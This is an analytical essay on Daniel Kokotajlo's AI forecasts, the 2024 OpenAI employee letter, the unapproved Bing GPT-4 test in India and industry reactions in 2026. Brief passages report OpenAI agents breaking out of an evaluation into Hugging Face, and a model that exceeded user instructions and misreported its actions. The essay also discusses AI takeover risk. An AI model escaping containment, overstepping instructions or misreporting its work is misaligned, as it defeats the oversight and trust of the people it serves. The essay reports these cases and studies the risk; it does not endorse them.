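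That subtlety caused confusion in January 2026, when newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast for AI destroying humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that the new forecast put autonomous coding in the early 2030s, instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034. The AI Futures Project objected that such articles had compared the old most likely year with a new figure of a different kind. The articles had also treated the default output of the group's website as Kokotajlo's view, but it used the assumptions of his colleague Eli Lifland, so 2034 was not Kokotajlo's date. The newspapers were right that his forecast had moved later, since his own median for AGI had slipped by more than two years since *AI 2027* came out.

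His forecasts then began to move earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought his median for an "Automated Coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. By July he expected full automation of AI research by the end of 2028. That milestone is different from AGI, so the table's last entry does not show that he had cut two years from his January forecast.

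The group's next update includes a simple version of the calculation. It assumes that "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, grows exponentially once one is subtracted from it. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

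The answer depends heavily on its first input. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the same formula gives about 44 months, or early 2030. His faster estimate draws partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may well overrate how much the company's product helps them.

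The AI Futures Project was somewhat reassured that two other methods, based on company revenue and on the length of tasks AI can complete, gave similar dates. It also admitted that its members might unconsciously have chosen inputs that confirmed their views. It estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. The group now states that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown would not prove them wrong.

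### What Plan A implies about the rest

Kokotajlo's team published a second scenario in 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to avoid a runaway acceleration of AI research, let each other verify compliance, and publish how companies train their models. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030. Rodriguez and Cox report that the team gave this plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo put the chance of "total catastrophe" at roughly 15 percent even if it did happen.

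These figures can be combined with the 70 percent, although the calculation is not one that Kokotajlo made. Suppose the plan has a 10 percent chance and the overall risk is 70 percent. If *x* is the average risk in all the other futures, then:

0.70 = (0.10 × 0.15) + (0.90 × *x*)

This gives *x* = 0.685 / 0.90, or about 76 percent. Across the authors' range for the plan's chances, *x* runs from about 73 to 84 percent. With these numbers, raising the chance of Plan A from 10 to 20 percent would cut the overall risk by about six percentage points.

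The comparison is uncertain because "catastrophe" may not mean the same thing in both estimates. If "total catastrophe" meant only the death of everyone, the right overall figure would be the 20 percent Kokotajlo gave Undark. The other futures would then average about 21 percent, and Plan A, at 15 percent, would look like a modest improvement for such an enormous political effort. Kokotajlo compared even Plan A to "playing Russian roulette with everyone" but considered every alternative worse. Knowing how much worse he considered them would require both estimates to cover the same event and be made at the same time.

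### Other people's numbers

Comparisons with other forecasters have the same problem. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, once put the chance of AI takeover at 22 percent, according to a summary in the Longterm Wiki. He separated takeover from extinction and from other ways of ruining humanity's future. Kokotajlo's nearly identical figure of 20 percent is for extinction, and a takeover need not kill everyone. Christiano's estimate is closer in meaning to Kokotajlo's statement that AI would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, which implies a chance above 50 percent, more than twice Christiano's figure. Christiano's estimate is also several years old.

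Timelines are easier to compare. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30 percent, nearly double its earlier estimate of about 15 percent. The post described these guesses as unstable. Kokotajlo's July median implies a 50 percent chance by the same date. His timeline is on the early side even among people who follow the same evidence closely and worry about the same outcome.

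Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who debated him for Undark, was much more skeptical. Narayanan put the chance of AGI by 2029 or 2030 at no more than 1 percent, and said one in a million would be perfectly reasonable. He pointed to 70 years of failed predictions. In the late 1950s, enthusiasts for early neural networks promised machines that would soon walk, talk and be conscious, though the designs of the time could never have come close. He argued that progress always feels exponential from the inside, but each method eventually levels off and researchers need a new one.

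Kokotajlo answered that automated researchers would find the new methods themselves, including ways for AI to learn on the job as quickly as people do. Narayanan accepted that this was possible and thought AI research was one of the easier kinds of work to automate. But he saw a huge gap between automating it and automating the skills of thousands of other professions. He said Kokotajlo's story needed many things to happen, each "independently unlikely".

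Much of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Narayanan is about whether the steps are independent. Five independent steps with a 50 percent chance each have only about a 3 percent chance of all happening. But if the first step would make the other four nearly certain, the chance of all five is close to 50 percent. Kokotajlo thinks automated research is that kind of first step, and Narayanan disagrees.

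Later evidence has supported Kokotajlo on research but left the wider question less settled. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks whose results can be verified. In August 2026 Kokotajlo told Lawfare that some people thought AGI had already arrived, given the range of tasks Claude Fable could do. An estimate of one in a million now looks indefensible, and even 1 percent looks far too low. The argument from past failures also applies to people who predicted that deep learning would "hit a wall", who, Kokotajlo notes, have a terrible record of their own.

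Besides disputing the dates, Narayanan said that if people ever depend on alignment to keep them safe, "we've already lost". He wanted external restrictions on what AI systems can do, much as people lock their doors rather than check that every stranger means well. Kokotajlo liked the point and wondered whether two years at OpenAI had lowered his standards. If such restrictions would hold against a superintelligence, his 70 percent is too high even on his own timeline. Kokotajlo has not shown that they would fail, but OpenAI agents broke out of an evaluation in July 2026, which suggests that the restrictions might.

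None of this provides a way to check the 70 percent itself. Kokotajlo's timeline can be proven wrong, and he told Narayanan that it would be if 2030 came without superintelligence. His estimate of catastrophe has no deadline, and a good outcome would not disprove it, because he gives one a 30 percent chance. There are also no past cases of civilisations building superintelligence from which to calculate a survival rate. The number is best read as a report of how worried a well-informed person is. It is still useful for testing whether that person's other beliefs are consistent, but it should not be given the same weight as a measured risk, such as the failure rate of an aircraft engine.

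Kokotajlo doubted that he and Narayanan could agree on policy when they disagreed so much about the technology. He then suggested laws requiring companies to tell the public and the government about their progress towards AGI. Narayanan strongly supported the idea because he thought it would also help against the dangers that worried him.

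## The charge of a reckless race, and how companies and commentators answered

On the day the letter came out, Kokotajlo told the New York Times, in a report the NZ Herald reprinted, that OpenAI was "recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI, a harsher accusation than any in the letter. Saunders told the paper that he had not signed up for an attitude of "Let's put things out into the world and see what happens". The letter does not use the words "reckless" or "race", and its signatories wrote only of the companies' financial incentives. Because the charge came from individual interviews, someone like Neel Nanda could sign the letter without endorsing it.

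### Why a race would weaken safety checks

According to the argument, the company that reaches AGI first can expect the most customers and investment, and perhaps a permanent lead. A company that holds a model back for three months of careful testing bears the whole loss from the delay while its competitors catch up, and it gains little safety if one of them releases something just as dangerous. Each company therefore has a reason to hurry, even if all of them would prefer that everybody went slower.

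Inside the company, the pressure falls on the people whose job is to say when a product isn't ready. Even managers with good intentions can shorten the tests, move computing power from safety research to products, or decide to fix a problem after launch.

Many insiders now accept most of this account. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". But calling the companies reckless goes further, because recklessness means knowingly running a serious risk without a good enough reason. A company can answer that it has a reason, since less careful competitors would set the pace if it dropped back. The strength of that answer depends on how careful the company itself is, so it matters a lot how its safety checks have worked in practice.

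### The Bing test in India

Kokotajlo gave the Times one specific example. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer, had a joint Deployment Safety Board, set up to review powerful models for major risks before release. Microsoft says the board's processes date to 2021, "well ahead of regulation" requiring them. Yet in 2022, Kokotajlo said, Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its search engine, Bing, in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, then unreleased. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft lacked the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

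This was hearsay, and Microsoft denied it. Its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

The public already knew that Microsoft had tested a chatbot in India and that it had behaved badly. Semafor reported in 2023 that the bot told one user she was "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) described an exchange from November 2022 in which the bot, known as Sydney, turned rude after a user compared it to a robot named Sofia. But nobody could tell from the bot's behavior which model it used.

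The first published evidence against the denial came from a 2025 book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Hagey wrote that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval and that OpenAI's independent board members heard about it only informally, according to Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, describes another lapse from the same winter. Altman told OpenAI's board that the joint safety body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that it had approved only one.

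Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later investigated Altman for the New Yorker. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) covered their article on 6 April 2026, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* reproduced its passage on India. After a board meeting, an employee took the board member Tasha McCauley aside and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, who then worked at OpenAI and later signed the letter, told the magazine, "It just was kind of completely ignored."

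Microsoft changed its account after that article appeared. It confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, from the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. The change therefore came no earlier than April 2026, some 22 months after Shaw's denial. Madhyamam gave no exact date and did not quote the confirmation, so Microsoft may have conceded which model it used without conceding that it lacked approval.

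Kokotajlo appears to have been right about the model. The claim that approval was missing rests on what insiders told Hagey and the New Yorker, and some of them had taken sides. Hilton signed the letter, and McCauley sat on the board that fired Altman in 2023.

The incident is a weaker example of OpenAI racing than it first looks, because Microsoft was the company in a hurry. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI had advised against the test. OpenAI also warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unreleased GPT-4 into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. OpenAI's failure was to let its partner skip a shared safety check without consequences. The known harm was slight, but if a partner can ignore a check when little is at stake, the check is unlikely to hold under the pressure of billions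 of dollars.

### Promises and safety checks inside OpenAI

In 2023 Kokotajlo told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety", spending more time and money on guarding against risks and less on improving its models. Kokotajlo said that Altman claimed to agree but that not much changed. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team by email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly".

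Kokotajlo is the only source for that conversation, but OpenAI did promise something like a pivot that year. When it announced the Superalignment team, it pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker, in a passage Mowshowitz quoted, that the real share was 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power. When Jan Leike complained, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told him the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept its better hardware for profitable work.

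The two percentages have different bases, because the pledge covered only what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 and its total kept growing. But the total would have had to grow at least tenfold to turn 20 percent into 2 percent while the team existed, which was less than a year.

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, according to the Sun Journal. The employees expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed that the company treated its new procedure as an afterthought.

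On 29 September 2026, IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned release of a new model because tests found that it could exceed a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done. This is evidence against the charge, since the company gave up a product it had meant to sell. But Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), published the same day, supported the charge by describing emails in which staff worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Both reports can be true, because cancelling a release does not prevent harm during testing, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

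OpenAI's public answer in June 2024 did not address any of this. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was "proud of our track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Held also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" for staff. A week earlier, the company had announced a new safety and security committee. Saunders told TIME that Altman felt the need to sit on every group that might oversee him, including that committee, "and nobody can say no to him". But Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, two directors who joined after Altman's firing, wrote in the Economist that they found him "highly forthcoming".

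Google declined to comment to the Times.

### Objections to the letter

Casey Newton, a technology journalist, thought the charges "thin". In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was the Bing test, which Microsoft denied. He added that the harms from language models had lately been "funnier than they have been terrifying". He also criticized people who sign such letters for failing to connect their worries to their own companies' products and policies, and for saying little about what safe development would look like.

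This was a fair reading of what was public in June 2024. Newton saw no confirmed allegations, but the denial he relied on no longer holds up, and one allegation, though only one, is now largely confirmed. He also reported the signatories' explanation that confidentiality agreements kept them from saying more, and he concluded that employees should be able to talk about the risks they see.

Fear of retaliation was another reason for silence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, said he wrote a memo about weak security at OpenAI and shared it with the board after a serious incident. The company gave him an official warning for doing so and later fired him, and he says it told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information. Zvi Mowshowitz, who summarised this account, stressed that it was only Aschenbrenner's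 side, but he had seen no denial from OpenAI more than a week after Aschenbrenner gave it.

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, had expected the letter to detail the dangers of bias, misinformation and loss of control. In *The Open Letter*, he called it "baffling" that the signatories wrote about contracts instead. He urged them to speak out regardless of the consequences, since they "can write books."

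Hammond was right that the letter says little about the dangers. His advice to the signatories is less convincing. He treated them all as former employees, but four still worked at OpenAI, and Hilton had warned that staff who disclosed secrets could be "fired and sued for damages". Kokotajlo had already done roughly what Hammond asked, by putting at risk equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

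The sharpest criticism came from Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI. He agreed that whistleblower protections should exist but called the letter's request to protect some disclosures of confidential information "obviously crazy". He wrote that it would give safety staff "carte blanche". He said employees had been discussing p(doom) "nonstop" with the support of company leaders, and the one rule was not to share secrets. If safety staff broke that rule, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and the people best placed to catch problems would be the last to learn of them.

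Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay or stop the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience answers Achiam's fear about people who object to a launch, but not quite his fear about leaks, since colleagues can much more easily accept someone who objects in a meeting than someone who might go to a newspaper afterwards.

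Mowshowitz took a position between theirs. He rejected the phrase "carte blanche", and the letter supports him, since its signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate internal and regulatory process once one exists. But he agreed with Achiam that the request went too far as written. He preferred that employees break confidentiality only in an extreme case and accept the consequences. He also doubted that there was only one red line. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who later worked at METR, partly supported him. She wrote that many researchers, herself included, had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies with more than a few trusted people, because of confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power over careers and collaborations.

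Kevin Roose noted in his Times report that some of the former employees had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has become concerned with preventing existential threats from AI and whose critics accuse it of promoting doomsday scenarios. These ties may help explain who signed the letter, but they have no bearing on factual questions such as whether Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India.

Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who represented the signatories without pay, defended them publicly. "Employees are an important line of safety defence," he told the Times, and that line fails if they cannot speak without retribution. Gary Marcus also wants someone outside the company to check its decisions, though he dismissed Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* scenario as fiction. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, which was about the New Yorker investigation and not the letter, Marcus asked whether Altman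 alone should decide to release a model that might enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. He answered that he "sure as hell wouldn't" want that.

Axios expected the letter to have no effect on investment in AI. Nothing since suggests that it was wrong.

### The reception in 2026

No current OpenAI employee signed the 2024 letter by name. Two years later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, openly signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which was easier to sign because it blamed competitive pressure in general and accused no employer. Its signatories requested only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, although typical headlines, such as ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), suggested they had asked for more.

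Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, revived the accusation when he announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

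Current employees, writing publicly under their own names, agreed with much of the charge. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Anna Wang of Anthropic, who called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers", and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who called the current pace "frankly terrifying". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano also backed the warning and saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

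Those who answered the charge agreed more about the danger than about who was to blame. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he believed it was "trying its best". On that view, a company can gamble with people's lives while acting as well as the race allows. Kokotajlo described the same mechanism without using the word "reckless". Zeteo's editors were less forgiving. When Drake Thomas of Anthropic said he would burn his equity for a 1 percent better chance of survival, they asked whether he would really do so once the company went public.

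The following weekend Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that building AI too fast is "reckless" and that a commercial "race to the bottom" makes its risks worse. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He proposed that AI companies first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states.

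Amodei argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. That is a reasonable defence against people who wanted a pause then, but it doesn't address Kokotajlo's request to Altman that year to put more resources into safety.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf, who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, agreed about the race to the bottom but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Like the letter's signatories, he did not think the industry should police itself.

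Amodei moved some way towards that position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlined principles for legislation, including mandatory audits and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. He conceded that his own company "accelerates the field" by staying ahead, though he thought its example had pushed competitors to be safer. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) was frustrated that Amodei asserted, without really arguing, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their job.

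Senior figures were ridiculed too. In November Christiano, by then on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures that there was perhaps a 20 percent chance of AI leaving them "dead or enslaved", or otherwise upending their lives, within a year. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, called the appearance "bizarre". Wilkins also made the warning sound more extreme by combining two estimates. Christiano's "coin flip" referred to AI takeover if companies built AI as fast as they could, and he gave no one-year deadline for it.

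Wilkins asked why researchers who believed such things were not "ripping the wires out of the walls". Hammond had made a gentler version of this demand in 2024. The question is a fair one to ask about Christiano's conduct, though he could answer that a board seat is one of the few places from which anyone can slow OpenAI down. But Christiano could be right about the odds even if his conduct were hypocritical, and Wilkins gave no argument that he was wrong about them.
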